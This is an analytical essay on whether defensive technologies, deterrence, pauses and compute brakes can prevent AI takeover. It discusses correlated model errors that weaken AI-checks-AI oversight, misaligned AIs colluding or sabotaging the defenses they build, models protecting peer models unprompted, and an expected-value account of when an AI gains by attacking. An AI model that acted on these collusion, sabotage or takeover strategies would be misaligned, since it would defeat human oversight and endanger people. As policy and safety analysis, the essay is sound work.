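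Buterin's worry came partly from Ethereum. The computers that maintain its records run one of several programs written by separate teams, so a bug in one program need not corrupt the whole network. This protection weakens if one program becomes too popular. One program, Prysm, once had more than 70 percent of the network. Its share fell below 45 percent because people made a deliberate effort to use the alternatives, and he did not think market forces alone would have reduced it. He noted that many other markets have turned out to be natural monopolies.

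Buterin expected AI to be even harder to balance. An AI that improves itself could pull ahead very quickly, and once AI systems are more powerful than people, nobody could restore the balance. Even a stable balance might not leave people in charge. Buterin asked readers to imagine being the legal slave of an eight-year-old. Most adults could probably talk the child into signing a paper that set them free. Several superintelligent AIs might manipulate people just as easily, even while keeping one another in check.

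By 2025 he was more hopeful. In *My response to AI 2027* he described the leading AI's power over everyone else as "a knob whose position is very much up for debate". Governments could adjust it by slowing the most dangerous work, spreading AI capabilities more widely and building defenses. The two essays are compatible if people act while they are still stronger than the AI systems. But in the later essay he doesn't explain who would maintain the balance after that. He also assumes that AI systems with different owners would act as separate forces, which they might not.

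### Five defenses with one flaw

Suppose five defenses protect a city's water supply, and each fails 20 percent of the time. If they fail independently, all five fail together with a probability of 0.2^5, or about 0.03 percent, which is roughly one attack in 3,000. Now suppose a tenth of each defense's failures come from a flaw that all five share. That flaw alone defeats all five 2 percent of the time, or in one attack out of 50.

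| Share of failures the defenses have in common | Chance that five defenses all fail | Chance that ten defenses all fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03% | 0.00001% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 2% | 2% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% |

Adding five more defenses helps enormously if they fail independently, but hardly at all if even 1 percent of failures are shared. A city whose defenses share failures would do better to make the existing ones less alike than to add more.

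An attacker can also look for a flaw that several AI systems share. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that security normally works in stages that are unlikely to fail in the same place, and that this protection weakens when similar AI models write the software, defend it and test it. It cites research in which inputs designed to fool one model also fooled others, more often when the models had similar structures. An attacker could therefore develop an attack on a model it had downloaded and use it against one it could not examine.

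### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Abram Demski doubted that having more AI companies would create the rivals Buterin's argument depends on. He argued that even hundreds or thousands of top companies would all train AI with similar methods and data.

Existing models share many mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 of them. On one set of questions with three wrong answers each, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected from random guessing. Sharing a developer added only about two percentage points after adjusting for accuracy. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines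 AI Oversight*, also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

Random guessing is a weak baseline for judging shared mistakes, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this in a study of 38 models and still found more shared mistakes than chance would produce. They also found a way to pick models that share fewer mistakes, by measuring how well a file-compression program could use patterns in one model's writing to compress another's. The better the compression, the more alike the processes behind the writing probably are. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance, shared failures fell from 0.167 in the most similar group of model pairs to 0.086 in the least similar.

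Someone who wants independent AI advisers might therefore do better to measure how differently they write than to buy from different companies. Differences in writing are only modestly related to independence, though, and even the pairs that write least alike are not fully independent.

Software engineers have faced this problem for decades in N-version programming, where separate teams write the same program and the finished versions vote on each answer. The method is very reliable if the versions fail independently, but *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts an early experiment in which human programmers' versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) repeated the test with twelve AI models and 224 programming problems. Groups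 of five versions achieved only 44 percent of the improvement that independence would have given, and groups from a single model less than 30 percent.

For example, suppose one version fails 10 percent of the time. Five independent versions voting together would fail about 0.9 percent of the time. Five versions that achieved 44 percent of that improvement would fail about 6 percent of the time. That is useful for ordinary software, but a much smaller improvement than someone would expect from five versions.

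Sometimes a group has a limit that no number of members can overcome. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, asked seven models to make trading decisions in 64 situations. They looked at the part of each decision that the gap between an asset's price and its true value did not explain. If that part has variance σ² in each of N models, and the average correlation between models is ρ, then the variance of the group's average is

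(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

The first term shrinks as the group grows, but the second does not. In the experiment, even an unlimited number of models could not have reduced the variance below about 0.010, about half the 0.021 for a single model. The correlation was higher between more capable models, and having the same developer made no significant difference.

Ross and colleagues also simulated markets to see when this similarity does harm. With accurate information, more AI traders kept prices closer to the true value. But when every trader read commentary falsely claiming that the value signal was 25 to 30 percent too high, the average error rose to five to seven times the baseline. Each market used copies of one model, so the simulation doesn't show how a mixed group would have done. It does suggest that an attacker might need only one persuasive lie to mislead every adviser built on the same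 model.

Other evidence that AI models make similar errors is weaker than it looks. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions, found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, and concluded that they behave like a single oracle with some noise. But the models' errors on each question were measured against the same outcome, which alone raises the correlation. Two forecasters who always answered "50 percent" would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they had nothing else in common.

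In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) raise a similar objection to claims that models give much the same answers to open-ended requests. Much of the reported similarity came from comparing answers to one question with answers to unrelated questions. Some similarity remained under a fairer comparison, and they left open whether the "hivemind" is real.

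Demski also mentioned that contaminated training data can make one AI act like another. In subliminal learning, a model trained on another model's output picks up that model's traits even when the output, such as a list of numbers, seems unrelated to them. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that the effect depends partly on features specific to one model and is weaker between different models. So a hidden trait would probably spread less easily between the AIs of companies that start from different models, though those AIs could still learn the same bad habits from data that openly shows them.

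None of this research shows that different AIs would share a goal, since two models can both fail a chemistry question and still have different goals. The evidence best supports Demski's claim when people use one AI to check another, because the checker may miss the same error. He also suggests that many companies might produce equally misaligned AIs. This is plausible if the misalignment comes from a training method they all use, but test scores cannot show whether he is right.

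### Defenses that the attacker builds

Different defenses may also fail together if the same untrustworthy AI built them all. Kokotajlo raised this possibility in reply to Buterin's complaint that *AI 2027* gives only the leading AI extraordinary powers. He imagined that during 2028 the leading companies and their AIs would absorb, partner with or crush their competitors. The world would still get cancer cures, but OpenBrain's AIs, DeepCent's AIs and their descendants would develop nearly all the new technology. If those two groups made a deal, everyone else would be shut out.

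Tom Davidson replied that sabotage is risky for the AI because human experts might notice what it had left out. Kokotajlo thought some people would conclude that the AI was malicious but would fail to persuade enough others. He accepted, though, that things would be different at a company whose whole staff wanted d/acc and distrusted the AI.

An AI that neglects defensive work is also more likely to be caught when many defenses could stop its takeover. Suppose that experts have a 30 percent chance of noticing each defense that the AI neglects. If only one defense would work, the AI has a 70 percent chance of neglecting it unnoticed. If any of ten would work, the AI has to neglect all ten, and its chance of doing so unnoticed falls to about 3 percent. This calculation assumes that the experts don't all overlook the same ideas, and experts who notice a neglected defense might still not act.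 But it gives d/acc's supporters a good reason to pursue many defenses at once instead of one.

Eli Lifland, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors, thought it might matter more whether people could test an AI's loyalty in 2028 than whether they could build a loyal one. The misaligned AI would then have to stop people from discovering how to run the test. Lifland thought a superintelligence could probably manage this, but that having to do so might seriously constrain an AI only somewhat more capable than people, especially if it had to hide its knowledge for a long time.

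Using a second AI as the inspector would help less than it seems to. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated less accurate models, because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself. The mistakes in these studies were unintentional, whereas a saboteur could deliberately look for ones its inspector would miss.

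Simple equipment is easier to inspect. Anyone with a particle counter can test an air filter, whichever AI designed it, but almost nobody could check a machine that manufactures and injects new drugs, such as the wearable device in Buterin's essay. Supporters of d/acc should therefore prefer defenses that people can test without trusting the designer, even if a more advanced design might protect them better.

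### Would rival AIs join forces?

Lukas Finnveden raised the possibility that AI systems with entirely different histories could all end up misaligned, then cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. Having separate companies and armies would not solve this problem. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AIs make a bargain of this kind when they design Consensus-1 together, supposedly to enforce a peace treaty between their countries.

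Today's systems offer some hints that cooperation could come easily. The research nonprofit METR (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that many copies of one developer's agents acted together in the July attack on Hugging Face. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, all eight models tested acted to protect another model without being asked. The researchers tentatively suggested that the models might be imitating the way people protect one another, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents (Fortune, 2026). Neither finding shows that rival superintelligences would trust one another with the future of the world.

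Davidson asked why a misaligned AI would make a deal with other AIs instead of with people. If even one AI sided with people, it could inform on all the others. People can also offer deals openly, while conspiring AIs have to hide their offers.

Finnveden supported offering AIs deals but did not think this would reliably prevent a takeover. One difficulty was how much humanity might have to offer. If three AIs expected a joint takeover to succeed 60 percent of the time and to give each of them a third of the world's resources, an AI that always wants more would expect to get 20 percent and would refuse anything less. With ten equal partners, the figure falls to 6 percent. Another commenter imagined an AI demanding 80 percent of all future resources in return for defeating the others. Finnveden thought humanity was unlikely to credibly offer large fractions, and that an outcome that depended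 on doing so would still be a great loss.

Davidson replied that many AIs might settle for much less. If an AI gains little from extra wealth, a modest but certain payment is better than a gamble on a third of everything. A few people with money could then make the offer without all of humanity agreeing. Finnveden accepted this for some AIs and suggested that a large Bitcoin wallet might be enough. But he had been worried about AIs that always want more, and he doubted that a few individuals could give an AI lasting legal rights or any other secure source of bargaining power without a government's support.

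Davidson and Finnveden also disagreed about whether distrust would hinder AIs planning to seize power. Davidson thought people had an advantage because they could rely on courts and a reputation for keeping the law, while the AIs would be lying and breaking laws and so would have less reason to believe one another. He compared the AIs to revolutionaries who turn on each other after they win. Finnveden expected the AIs to arrange the takeover so that each kept some power afterward and none had to rely on promises.

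Wei Dai suggested in 2019 that AIs could bind themselves to an agreement by merging into a jointly built successor whose goals were a compromise between their own. People have no comparable way to bind themselves. If AIs could verify that the successor really had the agreed goals, much of Davidson's argument about trust would fail. But verifying this may be as hard for them as alignment is for people, at least until they are far more capable than people.

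Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, rejected deals with a superintelligence altogether. He argued that people could not enforce such a deal, so the AI would betray them once they were no longer useful. He also argued that if people asked it for a tool to verify its honesty, it would give them one that didn't work. This is a strong argument against relying on a promise the AI would only have to keep after it had won, but a weaker one against paying an AI now for evidence that people can check now.

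Finally, Finnveden and Davidson disagreed about whether people could check the evidence. Finnveden thought that at some level of capability, people would probably be unable to tell which AIs were misaligned or which technical proposals would leave humans in control. An AI could make an argument too complicated for anyone to find the error, or rely on facts they couldn't check. Davidson thought some evidence would still be easy to understand, such as records of an AI trying to copy itself out of its company's computers. He accepted that conspirators might choose only plans that an informant couldn't explain, but pointed out that this would limit their options.

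By the end, Davidson had accepted that superintelligent AIs would eventually be competent enough to make useful deals, while people might not be. Finnveden thought people would probably fail to make a large offer even if it would save them. Kokotajlo asked Davidson to write a five-page scenario in which the deals work, and Finnveden said reading one might make the idea seem more likely to him.

Davidson's argument is most convincing when there are many conspirators who decide independently. If each has a 10 percent chance of informing on the others, the chance that at least one does is 27 percent with three conspirators and 88 percent with twenty. But if they are nearly identical, they will tend to make the same choice, and the chance stays close to 10 percent however many there are. Greater diversity among AI systems therefore makes it more likely that at least one will inform, and it also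 makes their failures more independent.

People could also build AI informants. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes agents whose only reward comes from detecting and reporting collusion. A report could lead to an audit without proving anything itself, and the risk of audits might deter other agents from colluding. The proposal fits markets and other settings where people can still investigate. However, the reward also gives an informant a reason to make false accusations, and an informant that comes from the same training process as the other agents might collude with them instead.

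### Should powerful AI spread?

Because he hopes for a balance, Buterin argues in his 2025 essay that it has become riskier to treat open-source AI as bad. He thinks defense is hopeless precisely when one actor gets very far ahead, so spreading technology helps preserve the conditions for defense. People who oppose open-source AI often assume instead that defense is hopeless and that a well-meaning group must therefore reach superintelligence first. Kokotajlo agreed with Buterin about the risk. But Buterin does not think that releasing the most advanced AI openly is enough to make speeding up its development good.

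Buterin opposes racing to beat China because, if one dominant AI is a source of danger, joining the leading company to help it win faster may make everyone less safe. He expects political pressure to tie such an AI closely to the military, which would make many ways of aligning it less effective. Even in the happier ending of *AI 2027*, where the United States slows down just long enough to make its AI's reasoning readable, humanity's survival depends on one superintelligent mind staying aligned. Buterin sees no clear way out of that dependence.

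Buterin has also worried about the people who would control a dominant AI. A Chinese proverb says "the sky is high and the emperor is far away", meaning that a distant ruler cannot watch everyone. In 2023, Buterin argued that AI could remove this limit by reading everything surveillance collects. Robot armies would remove another limit, because human soldiers and officials have sometimes refused to carry out atrocities.

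Dai shared the fear of concentration but was less hopeful about preventing it, because he worried that AI puts both defense and decentralization at a disadvantage. In 2019 he had argued that large organizations become inefficient partly because their members pursue their own interests. Copies of one AI working toward the same goal would not have this problem, so a single company or government could grow much larger before it became unwieldy. If he is right, decentralization will require constant effort, as it did in Ethereum, but against stronger economic pressure.

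Spreading AI also gives access to more people who would misuse it. Yonathan Arbel, who commented on the same exchange, pointed out that users already remove the safety training from downloadable models. He thought the next breakthrough might need so little computing power that anyone could run it on a small cloud service.

Both sides describe real risks, and which risk is greater depends on how well the other holders of powerful AI can defend against an attack. Suppose anyone who holds a very powerful AI has a 10 percent chance of attacking the world or losing control of an AI that does. With only one holder and nobody able to resist it, the chance of disaster is 10 percent. With many holders, more attacks will happen, but the others can defend against them.

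| Share of attacks the defenses stop | Chance of disaster with 20 holders | Chance of disaster with 1,000 holders |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18% | over 99.9% |
| 95% | 10% | 99% |
| 99% | 2% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.2% | 10% |

With 20 holders, spreading AI is safer than a monopoly if defenses stop more than about 95 percent of attacks, but with 1,000 holders they have to stop about 99.9 percent. A balance among several companies is therefore much easier to defend than a world where anyone can download the best model.

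The table treats every holder as equally strong, which overstates the risk from open models as long as they stay behind the frontier. A terrorist with last year's model is less dangerous if everyone else has this year's. The table also understates the risk of spreading powerful AI among many holders, because it assumes that the holders are independent. If one flaw made all 20 AIs misaligned and they joined forces, none would be left to run the defenses, and the risk would be at least as high as with one holder.

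These numbers support releasing a model when it mainly helps defenders catch up and holding it back when it gives many people a new means of attack. They don't support a general rule for or against openness. Buterin favors the Public AI initiative because it would spread AI capabilities widely. It could give more hospitals, cities and small countries capable AI without giving every user an unrestricted copy, but whoever ran the service would need to resist becoming another central authority.

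### Protecting targets or policing attackers

Bostrom considered an extreme case of the danger of spreading technology in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most inventions so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. In his best-known example, anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a few common materials. Nobody knew beforehand that physics would make it much harder.

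Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless humanity leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things almost everyone condemns, countries cannot reliably cooperate on global problems, and people have such varied motives that some would cause destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. If a million people could make a city-destroying weapon and one in 100,000 wanted to, there would be ten attackers. Even if police had a 99 percent chance of stopping each one, there would be about a 10 percent chance that they missed at least one.

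Bostrom considered what it would take to survive a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. One option was global surveillance close enough to stop people before they act. In one version, everybody would wear cameras and microphones, and AI would check the recordings for forbidden activity. He recognized that such a system could support tyranny. But he argued that nothing milder would work against some conceivable technologies, and that nobody knows whether any of them can be invented.

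Buterin objects that discussions of Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis often treat universal surveillance by a dominant power as the only solution. He would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves", and defenses don't require a world government. But some of the catastrophic technologies that Bostrom calls black balls may have no practical defense. Mirror bacteria might be one example, and Bostrom's hypothetical nuclear bomb that can be made in a kitchen would be another.

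Buterin and Kokotajlo disagree less than their slogans suggest, and mainly about superintelligence. Buterin asked for a larger share of protection to come from armor, which leaves room for some policing. Some of d/acc's own measures already police attackers, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA to stop them from getting the materials. An air filter, by contrast, is armor because it protects the victim whoever the attacker is.

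The best policing for d/acc would therefore be narrow. Checking DNA orders or the largest purchases of AI chips affects few suppliers and does not require watching what everyone says or does at home. Several bodies could each hold part of the information, so an AI that broke into one could not see or control everything. Such policing would help against weapons that still depend on something rare, but it would not stop a weapon that anyone could make from common materials.

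Someone also has to police the most powerful companies and governments. Kokotajlo wants an international arrangement that would be a single dominant power only in the sense that the United Nations Security Council is one. Noah Weinberger, a politics student, objected that the two countries most in need of restraint, the United States and China, each have a permanent veto on the Council. He allowed that they could in theory agree directly with each other, as nuclear powers have.

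### Deterrence between states

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a way for countries to police one another without a common authority. It describes a standoff called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a name that recalls the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, in which any country that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals could begin with spying and covert interference, move on to cyberattacks that damage power supplies or cooling systems, and bomb the data centers as a last resort.

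Sabotage is a more direct way to stop a country from pulling ahead than giving every country equally good AI. It also has an advantage in the case that troubled Kokotajlo, where OpenBrain's leaders wrongly trust their AI. People inside the company may never order the AI to stop, but a rival government doesn't share the leaders' confidence and has its own reasons to interfere.

The proposal combines deterrence with strict limits on who else gets the technology. Governments would track advanced chips and protect the most capable models from theft, so that terrorists cannot get them. This only partly conflicts with Buterin's case for spreading capability, since a country could secure its most dangerous models while sharing the tools that find software flaws or design vaccines. But if only a few governments held the strongest models, ordinary people would depend on those governments for protection,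 which d/acc was meant to avoid.

Deterrence also requires each country to notice in time that another is close to a decisive lead. Satellites can spot a large data center but not a better training method running inside it. A government that misjudged the danger could attack a harmless project and start a war, or wait until the other side's AI could protect itself. "Superintelligence Strategy" suggests making the threats clear in advance and building data centers away from cities, to reduce the chance of a misunderstanding and the number of deaths if an attack happened.

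The threat of sabotage works only while people control the means to carry it out. If both countries' AIs were misaligned and had agreed to share the world, each could assure its own government that the other side was behaving well. To detect this and respond, a government would need inspectors, intelligence officers and some weapons that did not depend on its AI.

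## What remains of the strategy if one system can defeat every defense at once?

If those precautions also fail and a misaligned system eventually becomes powerful enough to defeat every defense at once, air filters and verified software will not save anyone from its attack. But the same defenses might delay that point, give the system a reason not to attack, stop weaker attackers in the meantime, and help governments agree to limit AI before it becomes that powerful.

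### How much time do defenses buy?

A system that has to get past secure software and clean air needs more capability to take over than one that doesn't. If defenses multiply the capability it needs by k, and AI capability doubles every d months, then AI needs log2(k) extra doublings to reach the higher threshold. The delay in months is therefore

d × log2(k).

An eightfold rise takes three doublings, which is twelve months if capability doubles every four months but only three if it doubles every month.

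| Rise in the capability needed | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 7 months | 4 months | 1 month |
| 8-fold | 21 months | 12 months | 3 months |
| 64-fold | 42 months | 24 months | 6 months |

Slowing AI makes the same defenses more valuable. If the doubling time rose from four months to eight, the eightfold rise in the threshold would add 24 months instead of 12. Without the slowdown, people would have to raise the threshold 64-fold to gain 24 months.

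If progress accelerates, the delay can be very short. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 80 percent as long as the one before. Even an endless series of doublings would then take only 4/(1 − 0.8) = 20 months, so no defense could add a longer delay than that. An eightfold rise after the first six doublings would add about two and a half months. In practice, shortages of chips and electricity would keep the doublings from continuing forever, but the example shows why d/acc is weakest in the fast takeoff that worries its critics most.

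Nobody has measured k, and it depends on the easiest route still open to the attacker. If hacking, disease and persuasion were equally easy paths to takeover, and defenders made the first two eight times harder but persuasion only 1.5 times harder, k would be 1.5. With a doubling time of four months, that would give defenders about ten more weeks.

### Would the risk of failure deter an AI?

Buterin argues in *My response to AI 2027* that the risk of partial failure would deter a powerful AI. This argument is weaker if one system can defeat every defense, because that system would not fail. The risk would deter it only if it didn't know how strong it was. That is plausible, since it can't rehearse a takeover of the world. Defenses that differ from city to city would make the outcome harder to predict.

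Buterin doesn't say what the AI would have to want and believe to attack, but a simple calculation shows when it would gain by doing so. Let complete control be worth 1 to the AI, defeat 0, and its present position v. An attack that succeeds with probability p is then worth p, so the AI gains by attacking only if p is greater than v. An AI that expects to keep half of what it wants would need better than even odds, while one that expects people to shut it down next month has a v close to 0 and would gain by attacking even with a 5 percent chance of success.

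Whether an AI can be deterred also depends on its goals. Suppose it controls 20 percent of the world's resources. If it values every further share as much as the last, it should attack whenever its chance of success is above 20 percent. If its satisfaction grows with the square root of its share, its present position is worth about 45 percent as much to it as controlling everything, so it should attack only when its chance of success is above 45 percent. An AI with modest goals is therefore easier to deter. Deterrence also requires the AI to care about the future, because a system that cares only about finishing today's task doesn't mind losing its position tomorrow.

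The AI would also have to believe that people will leave it in place if it behaves, and that they could punish it if an attack failed. The first belief conflicts with good safety practice, since people who suspect an AI should retrain it or switch it off. The second requires survivors who can still act. An attack that killed most of humanity and left the rest without electricity might be a partial failure by Buterin's standard, but the AI would lose little from it.

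A patient AI might wait until its chance of success improves. If that chance will rise from 50 to 90 percent within a year, deterrence gives people a year, but the AI also gains factories and trust in that time. People benefit only if they use the year to discover the misalignment or reduce the AI's power. The AI might also strike early, despite poor odds, if a rival company were about to finish a stronger system with different goals. Slowing the whole industry would remove some of the pressure to strike early.

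### The attackers who come first

People will probably face many weaker attackers before they face one that can beat every defense. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* (2026) reports a warning from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about the July attack on Hugging Face. He thinks more capable systems that behaved the same way could do far more harm, for example by building lasting networks of hijacked computers. Better software security would limit that harm, whatever happens later.

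Protection against these attackers also affects how long it makes sense to delay superintelligence. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, works out when an ideal, fully effective pause would do more good than harm. He assumes that safe superintelligence would end ordinary deaths (about 0.75 percent of people a year) and other threats to civilization (which he puts at about 0.1 percent a year). Another year of delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks the early years of a pause would easily achieve that.

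Bostrom was less patient in 2026, concluding that even an ideal pause should last a few years at most. He counted only the interests of people alive today, who might die while waiting for superintelligence to cure them. Carlsmith gives much more weight to future generations.

His largest doubt is that the world might become more dangerous during the pause, because AI could spread the ability to make biological weapons faster than defenses improve. To take invented numbers, suppose the yearly risk of a pandemic that ends civilization rose to 2 percent. Each year of delay would then have to cut the risk from AI by more than 2 percentage points to be worthwhile. If clean air, early warning and protective equipment brought the pandemic risk down to 0.5 percent, a cut of more than half a point would be enough.

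The best reason to fund biological defenses, even if one expects a superintelligence to get around them, may be that they make a long pause less dangerous and so give people more time to solve the problem of superintelligence.

### Using AI before it can take over

In an earlier essay, Carlsmith says that safe AI development depends on three abilities: making more capable systems safe, judging how dangerous those systems are, and holding back when people are not ready for them. He counts making the wider world harder to attack as part of the first, so d/acc contributes to that ability but does not replace the other two.

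Carlsmith's next essay, "AI for AI safety" (2025), argues that people should try extremely hard to use AI labor to improve all three. The best opportunity is the period when AI is capable enough to find software flaws, design vaccines and help with alignment research but could not take over even if it were misaligned. Defenses lengthen that period by raising the capability level at which takeover becomes possible. If the period would otherwise last six months, raising that level eightfold extends it to 18 months when capability doubles every four months, and to nine months when it doubles every month.

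Somebody has to use the extra months well. A company can use its best model for defenses and alignment or for building a better model, and competition favors building the better model. The work on defenses and alignment also has to be trustworthy, which is difficult if the AI doing it might sabotage anything that threatens its plans. Carlsmith is most interested in AI systems that can safely do alignment research, because they could help make their successors safe.

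AI could also help people arrange a pause by evaluating risks, supporting negotiations and monitoring an agreement. Carlsmith cautions that if governments already know how to pause and lack only the political will, it isn't clear how much AI's help would matter. The same caution applies to d/acc's epistemic tools, because a minister with an excellent adviser may understand the danger and still have to face voters, investors and generals who don't understand it.

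### A brake on the world's chips

Buterin has proposed a "soft pause" for use when the will to slow down exists. It would cut the world's available computing power by about 90 to 99 percent for one to two years. He would want the ability to do this if he were convinced that legal liability was too weak.

In the more advanced version, manufacturers would build a trusted chip into industrial AI hardware. The hardware would keep running only if all three of a set of major international bodies, at least one without military ties, signed off each week. The same signatures would unlock every machine, so the bodies could not keep one country's data centers running while shutting down another's. Consumer laptops and phones would be exempt.

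Buterin thinks the brake would barely burden developers until someone used it, and that a year of emergency effort could easily achieve as much as a century of complacent work. Cutting computing power 10- to 100-fold could also decide a fast-moving fight against a runaway system by leaving it far fewer machines to run on. The all-or-nothing rule addresses his worry about militaries, which he considers the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster and which governments usually exempt from safety laws.

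This is a remarkable amount of power for a supporter of decentralization to give to three institutions. He limits it by letting them stop everyone but not choose whom to stop. But the hardware needs all three signatures, so any one institution could shut down most of the world's AI by refusing to sign. A government with influence over that institution could use the threat for its own purposes. A shutdown would also affect the AI systems that scan software and advise officials. Defenses that need little computing, such as air filters, would keep working.

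A system that could defeat every other defense might also defeat the brake by taking control of the signing bodies, finding a flaw in the chip, or using older hardware that has no lock. In *AI 2027* it would not need to do any of these, because the people who could withhold the signatures trust it. The brake is most useful earlier, when a weaker system has alarmed people and still depends on large data centers.

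Buterin accepts that the soft pause is a stopgap. He expects that in about five years a laptop will be able to do what a supercomputer can do today. In the single-winner case, building more defenses in that time would not be enough, and people would also need to solve alignment or reach some other lasting arrangement.

### Joining human and machine minds

Buterin hopes that in the long term there will be no separate superintelligence to fight. Companies would first build AI as tools that respond to their users rather than as highly autonomous agents. Virtual reality, sensors that read muscle signals, and brain implants would then speed up feedback between people and AI. Eventually, superintelligence would closely combine human and machine.

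Carlsmith's discussion of enhanced human labor suggests two difficulties for Buterin's plan to merge people with machines. He doubts that direct brain control of devices would help much, because the ability to operate devices isn't the main limit on how well people think. He also warns that human motives don't guarantee safety. People feel fairly safe around one another largely because no individual can overpower everybody else. A person who merged with a machine and became far more capable than others could come to dominate them, so the plan would work only if many people advanced together.

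Enhancing humans would also take time. According to Carlsmith, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, want a global pause first, and then enhanced humans to work on alignment. That order makes more sense than hoping brain implants will keep pace with AI that doubles in capability every few months.

A pause could depend on how far human abilities have advanced. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, proposes limits on how far superintelligence exceeds human intelligence. The limits could rise as human capabilities grow and as confidence in safety techniques increases. OpenAI argues that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding.

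### Control where offense wins

The international control that Kokotajlo favors could work even if offense beats defense, because it is meant to prevent anyone from building the attacking system. Inspectors would need to find large AI projects, which currently depend on huge numbers of specialized chips from a few suppliers. Finding them is much easier than anticipating every attack a superintelligence might think of.

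Rival countries may not agree to slow down. People often describe the race to build superintelligence as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by rushing, whatever the other does. Carlsmith thinks it may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if both go slowly.

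To see how much trust this requires, suppose, with invented numbers, that your country values surviving under its own leadership at 100, surviving under its rival's at 50, and a shared order at 75. Suppose also that each country is equally likely to finish first if both rush.

| | Rival goes slowly | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Your country goes slowly | 67.5 | 20 |
| Your country rushes | 50 | 35 |

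Going slowly is the better choice if the rival has more than about a 46 percent chance of doing the same. A government that raises its estimate of that chance from 30 to 60 percent should therefore switch from rushing to holding back, even if nothing else changes. Reliable inspection could provide that extra confidence. Buterin points out that many of the secure hardware technologies needed for cyber defense would also help verify a treaty on AI chips, so this part of d/acc is useful even if the defenses themselves would fail.

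Amodei shares the concern about verification, and says any agreement with an authoritarian government has to deal with the risk of secret violations. Carlsmith also worries that international control could concentrate power over AI, or give authoritarian states an advantage if democracies restrain only themselves. He is more hopeful about domestic rules, because a national government can already make every company within its borders wait.

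### The pauses of 2026

AI companies have begun to restrain themselves, but only briefly. In September 2026, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it calls "a real competitive cost". The same month, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slower progress in AI capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up.

On November 30 Amodei announced measures of his own. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model until at least January. The delay will last six weeks or more, according to a passage from the announcement quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei calls this very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more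 than a few months apart. Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security, according to *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026). Smaller research projects continue and will make up for part of the delay.

If capability doubles every four months, a defense that raised the capability needed for takeover by 27 percent would also gain six weeks. But that defense would delay every company's path to takeover, while Anthropic has delayed only itself. Carlsmith calls this kind of restraint "burning a lead", and a company can do it only until its lead runs out.

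Anthropic also adopted a policy of waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* notes that Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days. It also mentions a November METR study that found Anthropic's models are improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

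The length of the wait after each model matters most if AI takes over the work of improving AI. If each new model is twice as capable as the last and takes a month to build, an eightfold rise in the threshold adds three months. A 14-day wait after each model would stretch that to about four and a half months, and a 90-day wait to about twelve. Both figures are upper limits, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited.

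In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds the 14 days almost too inadequate for words. He compares Anthropic to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 kilometers an hour to 85 when he ought to stop. The comparison seems fair if the measure is meant to prevent a takeover by itself. But Amodei presents it as a first small step and an experiment, and it establishes the kind of rule that a government could later lengthen and impose on everyone.

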